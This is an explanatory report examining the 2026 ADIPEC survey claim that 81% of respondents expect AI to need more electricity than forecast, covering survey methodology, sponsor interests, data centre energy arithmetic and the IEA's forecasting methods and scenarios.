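# Is AI's Electricity Demand Underestimated? The October 2026 ADIPEC Survey and the Evidence

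## What the survey reported, and the terms needed to judge it

In a 2026 survey on the future of energy, 81% of respondents expect artificial intelligence (AI) to need more electricity than currently forecast, and 32% expect it to need much more. ADIPEC, an annual energy conference in Abu Dhabi, released the results on 22 October 2026 in the *ADIPEC Global Energy Report 2026: Power Shift*, the first edition of the report. Utilities, grid operators and governments use forecasts of electricity demand to decide which power stations and transmission lines to build, so if the respondents are right, some of those plans are too small.

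Companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of computers, most of them in data centres. The best-known forecasts of data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

### ADIPEC and its report

ADIPEC is the Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition & Conference. ADNOC, an energy and petrochemicals group, hosts the conference, and dmg events organises it. The Emirate of Abu Dhabi wholly owns ADNOC, according to an ADIPEC press release. ADIPEC expected more than 239,000 people and 2,250 exhibitors at the 2026 event, on 2–5 November.

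Many visitors still come to buy and sell oilfield equipment, but AI has become a second attraction. It was a central theme in 2025, as Smith reported in *Leaders call for coordinated AI investment at ADIPEC 2025*. ADNOC hosts the event, and its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the UAE's industry minister, was predicting rapid growth a year before the survey came out. He told the 2025 opening audience that electricity demand would keep surging through 2040 and that power for data centres would grow fourfold, according to The National's *Power equals knowledge* (2025).

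The report draws on the views of more than 1,800 business and energy leaders in 10 markets, according to ADIPEC's press release, *Global energy industry demonstrates confidence through uncertainty* (2026). The exact figure of 81% comes from an article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, titled *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives* (Essaid, 2026). It is consistent with ADIPEC's announcement, which gives only "more than four in five", as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in *ADIPEC Survey Finds Executives Expect AI to Push Power Demand Higher* (2026).

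### The published results

The 81% who expect AI's demand to be higher than forecast include the 32% who expect it to be much higher. That leaves about 49% who expect it to be higher, but not much higher. The remaining 19% or so either do not expect demand to exceed the forecasts or gave no view.

All of these figures are percentages of respondents, so 81% does not mean that demand will be 81% above the forecasts. The survey recorded opinions, and its organisers did not estimate how much electricity AI will use. They also put no number on "much higher". One respondent might expect AI to need 5% more than forecast and another 30% more, and both could belong to the same 49%. Most respondents think the forecasts are too low, but the results do not show by how much.

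Waters's *ADIPEC survey highlights confidence in Middle East energy sector* also reports that 71% of respondents see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Asked who will gain the most influence over global energy in the coming decade, 43% chose technology and AI companies. This was the most common answer, ahead of governments and regulators, financial institutions and traditional energy companies.

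Some 85% of respondents consider energy more attractive to invest in than it was five years ago, and 77% are optimistic about the next ten years. These answers are also opinions, and *ADIPEC Survey Finds 85% See Stronger Energy Investment Appeal* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that ADIPEC gave no figure for money committed or spent. The widest agreement, at 93%, was that the world will have to expand several energy sources to meet future demand rather than rely on a single dominant one. Respondents answered during a Middle East conflict that had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for the Gulf's oil and gas, earlier in the year, according to the Atlantic Council's *The 2026 Global Energy Agenda* (2026).

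In the survey's general results, respondents ranked delays in building and connecting grids as the second-biggest barrier to meeting future demand, after geopolitics, Waters reported. This complicates the 81% result, because a data centre that cannot get a grid connection uses no electricity from the grid. Slow grids could therefore keep AI's consumption down even if customers want far more AI than forecasters assumed. "Demand" can mean the electricity companies would like to use or the electricity they end up using, and only the second will show up in the statistics.

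### Data centres and accelerators

A data centre is a building full of computers, called servers, that store data and run software. Batteries and generators provide backup power if the grid fails. The IEA estimates that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage systems about 5%, and networking equipment up to 5%.

Much of the rest goes to cooling, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Cooling takes about 7% of the total at efficient sites of the largest class and more than 30% at some less efficient data centres that companies run for their own use. Engineers measure such overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overhead add 20% to the electricity the computers need.

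An ordinary server uses a central processing unit, a chip that is good at following varied instructions one after another. AI models mostly multiply and add very long lists of numbers, and a computer can do many of these calculations at the same time. An accelerator is a chip designed for this arithmetic. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed to draw images on screens. Companies use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to run the model each time someone uses it.

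Accelerators concentrate electricity use in a small space. The power AI servers draw relative to their size rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the agency expects another fourfold rise by 2027. By then, one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

An AI-focused data centre is one built mainly to house accelerators. A typical one uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, and the largest under construction when the IEA made that comparison will use 20 times as much.

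### Power and energy

News reports about AI's electricity demand give some figures in gigawatts, which measure power, and others in terawatt-hours, which measure energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, equal to its average power multiplied by the time. A 2-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes, a twentieth of an hour, uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours.

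The same arithmetic works for data centres, in bigger units. A conventional data centre draws around 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre that drew 25 megawatts all year would use 219,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.22 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, and a constant draw of one GW uses 8.76 TWh a year.

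Forecasters usually give data centres' electricity use in TWh per year. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 108 GW.

Companies would have to build more capacity than that average, because equipment does not always run at its maximum. Utilisation is the average power drawn as a share of the maximum the equipment could draw. If utilisation were 60%, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, an average draw of 108 GW would require equipment able to draw about 180 GW. Both figures would correctly describe the same data centres, the first as average draw and the second as capacity.

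Plans for new data centres usually give a figure in GW, and multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the most electricity the site could use annually. Actual use can be much lower. The IEA notes that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. Planners need to know both quantities because power lines and power stations must handle the highest draw in GW, while the fuel a power station burns in a year depends on the TWh it generates.

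### AI's electricity and that of all data centres

The survey result is about electricity demand from AI, but most published forecasts, including the IEA's 950 TWh, cover all data centres, which also handle email, video streaming and other work that has little to do with AI. The IEA found that electricity use in 2025 rose 17% across all data centres and 50% in AI-focused ones. From 2025 to 2030, it expects total use to roughly double, from 485 to 950 TWh, and AI-focused use to triple.

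They are easy to confuse. CE Report's *AI data centers to double electricity use by 2030* gives the rise from 485 to 950 TWh as the forecast for AI-focused data centres alone, which makes AI's electricity use look much larger than the IEA estimated. The photo caption in Essaid's article in The National correctly gives 950 TWh as the figure for data centres worldwide. But the headline above it is about AI, so a reader could easily mistake 950 TWh for the forecast that 81% of executives think is too low.

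AI's share is hard to measure because a data centre has one electricity bill for everything it does, so forecasters approximate it. One method is to count the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, which leaves out AI that runs in ordinary data centres and includes any other work the AI-focused ones do. Another is to count the electricity used by servers that contain accelerators, wherever they are. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* separates these "accelerated" servers from conventional ones and lists cooling separately, so its figure for accelerated servers excludes the electricity needed to cool them. Each method gives a different figure for what people loosely call AI's electricity demand.

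The distinction also changes what it would mean for the 81% to be right. Suppose AI makes up a third of the electricity in a forecast for all data centres. If AI uses 25% more than forecast and everything else uses the forecast amount, the forecast total will be only about 8% too low. The total could even be correct if ordinary servers used less than expected by the same amount. So if data centres do use about 950 TWh in 2030, that alone will not prove the respondents wrong about AI, and a higher total would not prove them right, because the extra electricity might have gone to something else.

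## Checking who was asked and what 81% can show

What the 81% can show depends on who answered the survey and what they were asked. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, did the research between August and October 2026, according to EconoTimes. It surveyed 1,528 decision-makers in energy, technology and AI, finance and investment, and manufacturing. It also polled 304 oil and gas leaders separately and interviewed executives.

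The two polls add up to 1,832 people, which fits the total of more than 1,800 in ADIPEC's announcement. But this doesn't confirm how many people answered each poll, or which respondents the 81% describes.

### Whose answers make up the 81%

It is uncertain which group of respondents the 81% is a share of. The headline of Essaid's article calls them "energy executives", while Waters calls them "energy insiders". Read literally, either phrase would exclude the financiers, manufacturers and technology companies that Kekst CNC surveyed.

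Journalists seem to have used these labels loosely. Sergie (2026), the editor of Semafor Gulf, titled an article *Survey: Energy executives upbeat about Gulf opportunities despite war*, but its summary describes a poll of more than 1,800 people, the total who took part. The 85% who find energy more attractive to invest in than five years ago are "energy insiders" in Waters's article, "global energy leaders" in Sustainability Online's *Global energy sector 'more attractive' to investors* (2026) and "surveyed decision-makers" in EconoTimes.

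Waters also reported that around half of oil and gas producers named Asia Pacific and the Middle East among their most important customer regions for the next five years. Only a company that sells oil or gas could answer that question, so it was probably part of the poll of 304. The more general questions, including the one about AI, probably went to the 1,528. This is an inference, since neither EconoTimes nor Waters says which group answered the AI question.

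If the 81% is a share of all 1,528 respondents, energy executives may hold rather different views from those in the headline. EconoTimes does not report how many respondents work in each sector. Suppose each of the four sectors supplied a quarter of them. The overall result would be 81% if 69% of respondents in energy and 85% in the other three sectors expected AI to exceed the forecasts. It would also be 81% if the shares were 90% in energy and 78% in the other sectors.

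The mix of countries could matter in the same way. ADIPEC's summary of the report does not name the 10 markets. Answers to at least one question differed by region. According to Semafor figures that EconoTimes cited, 64% of all respondents said the energy system had proved more resilient than they expected, but about a third of executives in Asia's energy-importing economies found it less resilient. An executive in a country where companies are building many data centres might also see AI's electricity needs differently from one in a country with few.

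### Sampling error and recruitment

Pollsters often publish a margin of error with their results. It measures how far a result is likely to be from the truth purely by chance, when the pollster has picked respondents at random. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people in the base. For 81% of 1,528 people, the square root of 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,528 is about 0.010. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.020, or 2 percentage points. If a pollster drew many random samples of 1,528 people, about 95% of the samples would give a result within 2 points of the true share.

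The table applies the formula to each possible base. The figure for energy respondents alone again rests on the assumption that they make up a quarter of the 1,528.

| Possible survey base | People | Margin on the 81% | Margin on the 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both polls together | 1,832 | ±1.8 points | ±2.1 points |
| Survey of four sectors | 1,528 | ±2.0 points | ±2.3 points |
| Energy respondents in that survey | about 382 | ±3.9 points | ±4.7 points |
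| Oil and gas poll | 304 | ±4.4 points | ±5.2 points |

Results for single countries would be much less certain. If Kekst CNC spread the 304 oil and gas leaders evenly across 10 markets, it surveyed about 30 in each, and the margin of error on 81% of 30 people is plus or minus 14 points.

These margins are calculated as if every executive had the same chance of being sampled, but nobody has a complete list of business and energy leaders. Companies that survey executives usually recruit them through professional contacts or online panels of people who have signed up to answer questions. EconoTimes does not report how Kekst CNC found its respondents. If it used methods like these, the margins do not account for the main risk, which is that the people who took part think differently from those who did not. For example, an executive who is excited about AI may be more willing to answer questions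 about it. A larger sample would not solve this, because the extra respondents would be recruited the same way.

If executives who expect AI's electricity demand to exceed the forecasts were twice as likely to take part as the rest, a true share of about 68% would appear in the survey as 81%. For the true share to be only 50%, they would have to have been more than four times as likely to take part. Recruitment could therefore have moved the result by 10 points or more, but only a very lopsided sample could have turned a minority view into an 81% majority.

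Some sponsors publish a margin of error even for recruited samples. Interviewers for the 2025 edition of ADNOC's *Powering Possible*, a survey on AI and energy, questioned 850 people found through an online panel and individual recruitment. ADNOC gives a margin of ±3.4 points, which is what the formula yields for 850 randomly chosen people who split evenly on a question. This margin, too, therefore covers only random sampling error.

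### What the question left open

Waters reports that respondents expect electricity demand from AI to exceed "current forecasts", but does not say whose forecasts or for which year. The IEA's base case, its central scenario, is the best known, though an executive might equally have thought of a forecast by a bank, a national grid operator or their own company's planning department. Some may have had no particular number in mind.

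People can then agree that the forecasts are too low without agreeing on how much electricity data centres will use. Take three imaginary respondents, all thinking of data centres worldwide in 2030:

- One knows the IEA's figure of 950 TWh and expects 1,100 TWh.
- Another has seen a bank's forecast of 1,300 TWh and expects 1,400 TWh.
- A third vaguely remembers a forecast of 700 TWh and expects 900 TWh.

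All three would count towards the 81%, even though their estimates range from 900 to 1,400 TWh and the third expects less than the IEA does. Two people who both expect 1,000 TWh would also give different answers if one compared it with 950 TWh and the other with 1,100 TWh.

The missing year causes a similar problem. According to EconoTimes, the IEA expects slow grid connections and limited equipment supplies to hold back new data centres in the near term, but says faster construction and more energy-intensive uses of AI could push demand higher after 2030. A respondent thinking of 2035 could expect demand to exceed current forecasts and still accept the IEA's figure for 2030.

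Less is known about the answer options, including the wording of the milder one that 49% chose. "Slightly higher" would suggest that planners need only small corrections, while "higher" could cover almost anything short of "much higher". Many people also avoid the end of a scale when they are unsure, so a milder answer can reflect either a small expected difference or a lack of confidence.

The remaining 19% are even harder to interpret. If people who did not know made up 15 of those 19 points, 95% of those with an opinion thought the forecasts too low. If that share instead expected less demand than forecast, respondents would have been in real disagreement. And if Kekst CNC offered no "don't know" option, respondents who had never looked at a forecast had to guess. These could include a fair number of the managers in manufacturing or finance.

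The form of the question can also affect the result. When pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree, some respondents tend to agree whatever the statement is. A question that offers "higher", "about the same" and "lower" as equal choices avoids most of this bias. EconoTimes and Waters report the results but not the wording, so it is unclear which form Kekst CNC used.

A more informative survey would have named a forecast and a year and asked respondents for their own number. The Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, did something similar in its 2026 survey of the energy sector, which asked when world oil use would peak. The average answer was late 2038, a few months later than in the previous year's survey. Such answers can show how far apart respondents are and whether they have changed their minds, and readers can later check them against events. A question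 about data centres' electricity use in 2030 would have had the same advantages.

### Interests and knowledge

The companies behind the survey have reasons to welcome a high number. ADNOC, the conference host, sells natural gas, which many power stations burn. If electricity demand grows faster than forecast, the case for investing in gas production becomes stronger. The organiser, dmg events, runs a trade fair for companies that build and equip energy projects, and it benefits when those companies expect growth.

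Both had publicly connected AI with growing energy demand before Kekst CNC began its research. Three months earlier, in May 2026, Industrial Tech Mag's *ADIPEC 2026* (2026), a promotional text for the conference, listed AI as one of four causes of rising long-term demand, alongside population growth, industry and electrification. When the results came out, Christopher Hudson, the president of dmg events, said that "confidence alone won't meet that demand" and called for more investment and infrastructure. He also presented ADIPEC as the place where the industry makes such decisions, Sustainability Online reported. EconoTimes' *dmg events President Says AI Growth Raises Need for a Broad Energy Mix* (2026) reports that he argued during the conference that the growth of AI had increased the need to expand energy supply, and that oil and gas would contribute along with renewables and newer technologies.

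There is no evidence that anyone altered the results, but a sponsor can influence what the public learns from a survey in other ways, such as choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the press release. The published findings largely support the case for building more energy infrastructure. That does not make the 81% false, but it is a reason to ask for the full questionnaire and tables.

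Respondents have their own interests, which differ by sector. Gas producers, power companies and makers of turbines or transformers would sell more if AI needed more electricity. Technology companies want grid connections and want investors to believe in AI's growth, although high forecasts can also bring complaints about electricity bills. Manufacturers that mainly buy electricity have the least to gain, because they would compete with data centres for power and might pay more. If they were as likely as gas producers to expect demand above the forecasts, self-interest would be a weak explanation for the 81%, but EconoTimes gives no breakdown by sector.

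The Atlantic Council's survey shows how closely expectations can follow occupation. Among respondents in oil and gas, 46% said natural gas would be a "destination fuel", one with a lasting role of its own rather than a complement to renewables, compared with 12% of those in renewable energy. Among the few respondents who work in nuclear power, 62% expected nuclear energy to be a primary energy source in both developed and emerging economies by 2050, compared with about a quarter of all respondents. The editors remarked that few people see their own industry declining any time soon.

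These gaps could exist even if no one answered strategically. Someone who believes in gas is more likely to take a job in the gas industry, and people in any industry hear its arguments more often than its critics'. Whatever the cause, a sample with many people from one industry will tend to reflect that industry's outlook.

However, some respondents know things that public forecasters learn late or never. A turbine manufacturer knows its orders, a utility receives developers' requests to connect new data centres, and a technology company knows its own construction plans. If forecasts rest on older or incomplete information, these respondents could be the first to notice any resulting error.

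Their information is also biased, though. Many connection requests never result in a building, and a developer may apply to several utilities for a single data centre. Executives at each utility might then count it as a new customer and report that demand looks higher than forecast. Equipment makers could likewise mistake orders placed early to secure a position in a long queue for extra demand. Both groups would be right about what they see, but adding up their reports would count some electricity more than once.

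Other respondents probably relied on the news, which gave plenty of reasons in 2026 to expect rapid growth. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Forecasters also had these figures, and the IEA kept its central projection close to the previous year's after taking them into account, as EconoTimes noted. Executives who judged the forecasts too low because of such headlines would therefore add little to what the IEA already knew. Those who knew of unpublished orders or contracts would add more, but the survey's percentage doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

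The 81% of 1,528 people, or about 1,240, should not count as 1,240 independent pieces of evidence, because executives read the same newspapers, attend the same conferences and hear the same suppliers describe their backlogs. If a shared source is wrong, most of them can be wrong too.

### Other industry surveys

Several organisations surveyed the energy industry in 2025 and 2026, but few asked anything close to ADIPEC's question about AI. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies and advises energy projects, runs its annual survey with FT Longitude, a research company owned by the Financial Times. More than 1,000 senior professionals, from board members to senior engineers, took part between January and March 2026, according to DNV's *About Energy Industry Insights*. DNV's *Demand and disruption* highlights findings on energy security and the pace of the energy transition. The World Energy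 Council, an international network of energy organisations, highlights congested grids and disputes over costs in its *World Energy Issues Monitor 2026*. Neither organisation's highlights include a result on how AI's electricity demand compares with forecasts.

The Atlantic Council's survey covers more countries than ADIPEC's, with 1,051 responses from 97 countries collected between 12 January and 12 February 2026. Research institutes and energy organisations in several regions helped distribute the questionnaire to their own communities, so this was not a random sample either. The Atlantic Council's *Global Energy Agenda full survey results* include no question about whether AI will need more electricity than forecast. The closest question is about how AI will affect several parts of the energy system over the next ten years. *Annual survey*, an online questionnaire with the same question,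 offers a five-point scale from "greatly reduce" to "greatly increase" for energy prices, energy efficiency and three other items.

Respondents expected AI to raise energy prices, which the Atlantic Council attributes to AI's own power needs. This fits the ADIPEC result only loosely. Prices can rise even if AI uses exactly as much electricity as forecast, because grids and power stations may not expand in time. The organisations behind the two surveys also have some connections. The Atlantic Council arranged a June 2025 summit on AI and energy with XRG, ADNOC's international investment company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, according to a press release listed under the Atlantic Council's *Recent analysis*.

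The closest comparison is the 2026 edition of *Powering Possible*, which ADNOC published with XRG and Microsoft a week after ADIPEC's survey came out. Waters reports in *Powering Possible 2026 report highlights contribution of AI to energy resilience* that 74% of energy leaders surveyed expect AI to increase energy consumption by 2030. Unlike ADIPEC's question, this one specifies a year, but it is much easier to say yes to because it asks only whether consumption will rise. Someone who fully accepts the IEA's forecast could answer yes, since the IEA already expects AI to use far more electricity by 2030.

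Agreement with the easier statement should therefore be higher than agreement with ADIPEC's, but it is 7 points lower. Respondents may have considered AI's overall effect on energy consumption, including the energy it can help companies save elsewhere. Someone who expects large savings could answer no while still expecting data centres to use more electricity than forecast. The surveys also reached different people. ADNOC's 2025 sample had 650 business decision-makers and 200 more senior leaders, with 200 of the 850 in the United States, 150 in Europe and 100 each in Japan, Australia, India, Brazil and China.

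In the same 2026 survey, only 52% of respondents were confident that existing infrastructure could meet AI's electricity demand, the same share as in 2025. Waters also reported that 67% named modernising the grid as an investment priority for supporting AI, ahead of energy storage at 42%. These answers resemble the concern about grid delays in ADIPEC's own results, but they are not independent confirmation because the survey has the same main sponsor.

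## How forecasts of AI's electricity demand are made

The executives in ADIPEC's survey compared their expectations with "current forecasts", which are made in different ways. Some forecasters estimate how many computers data centres contain and how much electricity each computer uses. Others add up the data centres that developers plan to build. For later years, forecasters often draw up scenarios from assumptions about technology and the economy. Large forecasts, including the IEA's, usually combine these methods.

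### Counting the equipment

An equipment count multiplies the number of accelerators in use by several other quantities:

annual electricity use = accelerators × power per accelerator × utilisation × PUE × 8,760 hours

The power figure covers the accelerator and its share of the rest of the server, such as the central processor, memory and fans. It is the most this equipment can draw. Multiplying it by utilisation gives the average draw, and multiplying that by PUE adds the data centre's overhead.

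Suppose a company runs one million accelerators that can each draw 1.4 kilowatts, with a utilisation of 80% and a PUE of 1.2.

1. One million accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts can draw 1.4 GW.
2. At 80% utilisation, they draw 1.12 GW on average.
3. With a PUE of 1.2, the data centres that house them draw about 1.34 GW.
4. Over 8,760 hours, that comes to about 11.8 TWh.

At 60% utilisation, the same accelerators in the same buildings would use 8.8 TWh, a quarter less than in the first case.

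Because the formula multiplies its inputs, errors in them multiply too. If the number of accelerators, the power of each, utilisation and PUE all turn out 10% higher than assumed, electricity use will be 46% higher than forecast. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a forecast can be right by luck even when its inputs are wrong.

To forecast electricity demand in a future year, forecasters estimate how many accelerators will be running then. They start with today's stock, add the accelerators that manufacturers will ship and subtract those that owners will retire. The stock can grow quickly even if annual shipments stay the same. If two million accelerators are running today, manufacturers ship one million a year and owners retire 200,000 a year, the stock will triple to six million in five years.

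A forecast for all data centres needs a similar calculation for ordinary servers, storage and networking equipment. Forecasts also need to account for when servers start running, since one that starts in July uses only half a year's electricity in its first calendar year.

### Inputs that are poorly known

No public register lists the world's accelerators. Chip companies publish their revenue but rarely the number of chips they sell, so research firms estimate shipments from what they know about factories and orders. The number of chips shipped also differs from the number in use, because some are kept in storage until a building has power for them. Forecasters also have to guess how long owners will keep running old accelerators once better ones are available.

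Utilisation is probably harder to estimate. A company may report that its chips are busy 90% of the time, but a busy chip can draw much less than its maximum, and an idle one still draws some power. A single meter reading would also be unreliable, because the servers' draw in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. A reliable average would require readings over a long period, which usually only the data centre's operator has.

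More is known about PUE. The IEA's 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts it at about 1.1 to 1.2 for the best of the largest data centres, and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones and those that companies run for their own use. With a PUE of 1.6, the million accelerators in the example would use 15.7 TWh instead of 11.8 TWh. But most new accelerators probably go into large, modern buildings, so the plausible range of PUE is narrower for AI than for data centres in general.

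Companies could fill many of these gaps, but they publish little. The IEA had to estimate the electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, from figures on its water use. It estimated that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, a little over a quarter of the roughly 415 TWh used by all data centres, so full disclosure by these four companies would have covered only that share. Some AI companies have published how much electricity one text query uses, but none of them has said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, video generation, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and other work.

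They have commercial reasons for keeping such figures private. If a company published each site's electricity use, competitors could estimate how many accelerators it owned. Investors could learn from utilisation figures how much equipment was idle, which matters a great deal when a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. A breakdown by service would help rivals work out what each service costs to run.

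As a result, even the starting point of a forecast is an estimate. The IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 comes from a model because no one has added up meter readings from all the world's data centres. If the true figure was 10% higher and the IEA's growth rate is right, data centres will use about 1,045 TWh in 2030 rather than 950 TWh.

### Adding up planned data centres

Another way to forecast demand is to list the data centres that developers have announced or asked to connect to the grid. Forecasters always have to make large deductions from this list, known as the pipeline. If developers in a region had requested connections for 20 GW, for example, the forecast would be well below 20 GW.

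1. The forecaster finds that a quarter of this capacity consists of duplicate requests, which leaves 15 GW.
2. If developers complete 40% of the rest by the target year, 6 GW will be in operation.
3. If those data centres draw half of the power they asked for on average, the average draw will be 3 GW.
4. Over a year, that comes to about 26 TWh.

Assuming that all 20 GW would run constantly gives 175 TWh, more than six times as much. A smaller change, such as assuming that developers complete 60% of the remaining projects instead of 40%, raises the result to 39 TWh.

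Duplicate requests arise because a developer who wants one data centre often does not know where it can get power soonest. It can apply to three utilities, accept the best offer and withdraw the other two requests. Cyprus Mail's *tariff wars threaten data centre boom slow ai growth* (2025) reports that by April 2025 American utilities had received requests for more power than their peak demand or existing generating capacity, which raised concerns that technology companies were approaching several utilities at once.

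Utilities can find some, but not all, duplicate requests by comparing their lists. A technology company might negotiate with three property developers, and each developer might request power under its own name for what will be a single data centre.

A forecaster can also deduct too much. Suppose developers complete 30% of the projects in a utility's queue. That percentage is low partly because some applicants built elsewhere. A forecaster who removes duplicate requests and then applies the 30% deducts the same withdrawn requests twice.

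The IEA reports that large users' requests to connect to the main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. Data centres made up around three-quarters of the queue in December 2024. The state's record demand is 85 GW, so connecting every applicant at full power would require a system several times as large.

Other places have similar queues. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *iea warns ai data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Requests in Alberta, Canada, reached 16 GW, also above peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW. *Ny prognos* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that data centres waiting for a connection in Virginia and Finland would also need more power than each area's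 current peak demand.

Figures for grid connection queues are poor guides to how much electricity AI will use. A long queue gives developers a reason to apply earlier and in more places, which makes the queue longer. Many grid operators are also starting to require larger advance payments and proof that a project is ready, so developers may withdraw weak requests even if their real plans have not changed.

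Some forecasters therefore judge each project separately, looking at its grid connection, equipment orders and permits. *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), from the research and consulting company Rystad Energy, does this and concludes that more than half of the power capacity in announced data centre projects is unlikely to be built by 2035.

This approach works less well when a few projects make up much of the total. Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, reports that 93 giant AI sites could draw 50 GW, an average of more than 500 MW each. If they drew that much all year, they would use 438 TWh, close to what the IEA expects all AI-focused data centres to use in 2030. In the Middle East, the planned gigawatt-scale sites are about ten times as large as all the data centres operating there today, so one cancellation could change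 the region's forecast.

A pipeline is also of little use for forecasting demand further ahead. Companies can build a data centre in two or three years, so many of those that will open in 2033 are not on any list yet. A forecast based only on today's projects could therefore be too low for 2035. It could also be too high for 2028, because some of those projects will fail.

### Building scenarios

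For those later years, forecasters have to make assumptions about how much people will use AI and how efficient it will become. In the simplest forecasts, electricity use equals the amount of work AI does multiplied by the electricity used per unit of work.

Changing one assumption by five percentage points can greatly change a forecast. Suppose the amount of work grows by 60% a year and the electricity needed for each unit falls by 25% a year. Total use then grows by 20% a year, because 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2, and after five years it is about 2.5 times its original level. If the electricity per unit falls by 30% a year instead, total use after five years is about 1.8 times its original level. If it falls by 20% a year, total use is about 3.4 times its original level.

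Forecasters then check whether companies could build and pay for that much equipment. The IEA estimates that its central projection would require $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. AI companies cannot pay for all of this themselves, so they depend on lenders and shareholders who expect AI to earn the money back. A scenario with weak AI revenue should therefore include less investment and fewer servers.

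A forecaster can change one assumption at a time to see which matter most. But a scenario's accuracy depends on its assumptions, and two careful teams can choose different ones. Readers also cannot tell how likely each scenario is unless the forecast includes probabilities. The middle scenario is not necessarily the most likely, and actual demand can fall outside the range.

### The IEA's forecast

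Up to 2030, the IEA's forecast is based mainly on a count of equipment. Its model starts with servers shipped to data centres and uses the technology industry's projections for the next five years, including data from Omdia, a technology research firm. In the Base Case, accelerator shipments in 2030 are 2.2 times those of 2025, in line with these projections. If the industry overestimates or underestimates its own sales, the IEA's forecast will probably be too high or too low as well.

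In the Base Case, companies add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not including cooling or ordinary servers. At 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, one year's additions would use about 126 TWh annually, more than a quarter of the 465 TWh that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030. Some of the new servers will replace old ones, so total demand will rise by less than that. Even so, the 2030 result depends heavily on servers that manufacturers will ship in 2028 and 2029.

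The Base Case forecasts 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which would be around 3% of world electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency forecasts world demand of 33,600 TWh in 2030. The 950 TWh is 2.8% of that, consistent with the 3% figure.

AI-focused data centres account for most of the increase. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA slide presentation with the same title as the report, shows electricity use in conventional data centres growing by 40% over the five years. If conventional data centres use the remaining 485 TWh in 2030, they used about 345 TWh in 2025, which leaves about 140 TWh for AI-focused ones that year. The AI-focused data centres' share would then rise from 29% to 49%, and they would account for about 70% of the growth.

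With these shares, if AI-focused data centres used 25% more electricity than the IEA expects in 2030 and other data centres matched the forecast, the total would be 1,066 TWh, 12% above the Base Case.

The IEA wrote that booming investment and growing project pipelines seemed to justify raising its forecast, but that financial and physical limits on construction outweighed them. Executives who cite the same investment and pipelines may therefore disagree with the IEA mainly about how strict those limits are.

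Three other cases use different assumptions. The table gives the 2035 levels from the IEA's 2025 edition. The Base Case figure is calculated from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45% higher.

| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Central view of AI's growth, investment and shortages | About 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, while chip supplies, energy equipment and grid connections improve | Over 1,700 TWh |
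| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI as in the Base Case, but more efficient models, chips and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weaker revenue from AI and local delays | About 700 TWh |

In the Headwinds Case, electricity use reaches 670 TWh in 2030, Cyprus Mail reports, and then hardly grows. People still use more AI every year, but more efficient equipment offsets most of the extra electricity demand. The High Efficiency Case also has lower electricity use than the Base Case, but here people use just as much AI, and the saving of more than 15% comes entirely from technology. Someone who expects AI to be very popular could therefore still expect less electricity use than the IEA's central projection.

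In its 2026 report, the IEA kept these four cases but changed their timing. In the earlier edition, Lift-Off reached about three times the 2024 level by 2030, which would be close to 1,250 TWh. The IEA now places it nearer to the Base Case for the next few years, because shortages make such fast growth less likely. Headwinds and High Efficiency also stay close to the Base Case for longer, because companies have already committed so much money. The range across the four cases is therefore narrower up to 2030 and widens afterwards.

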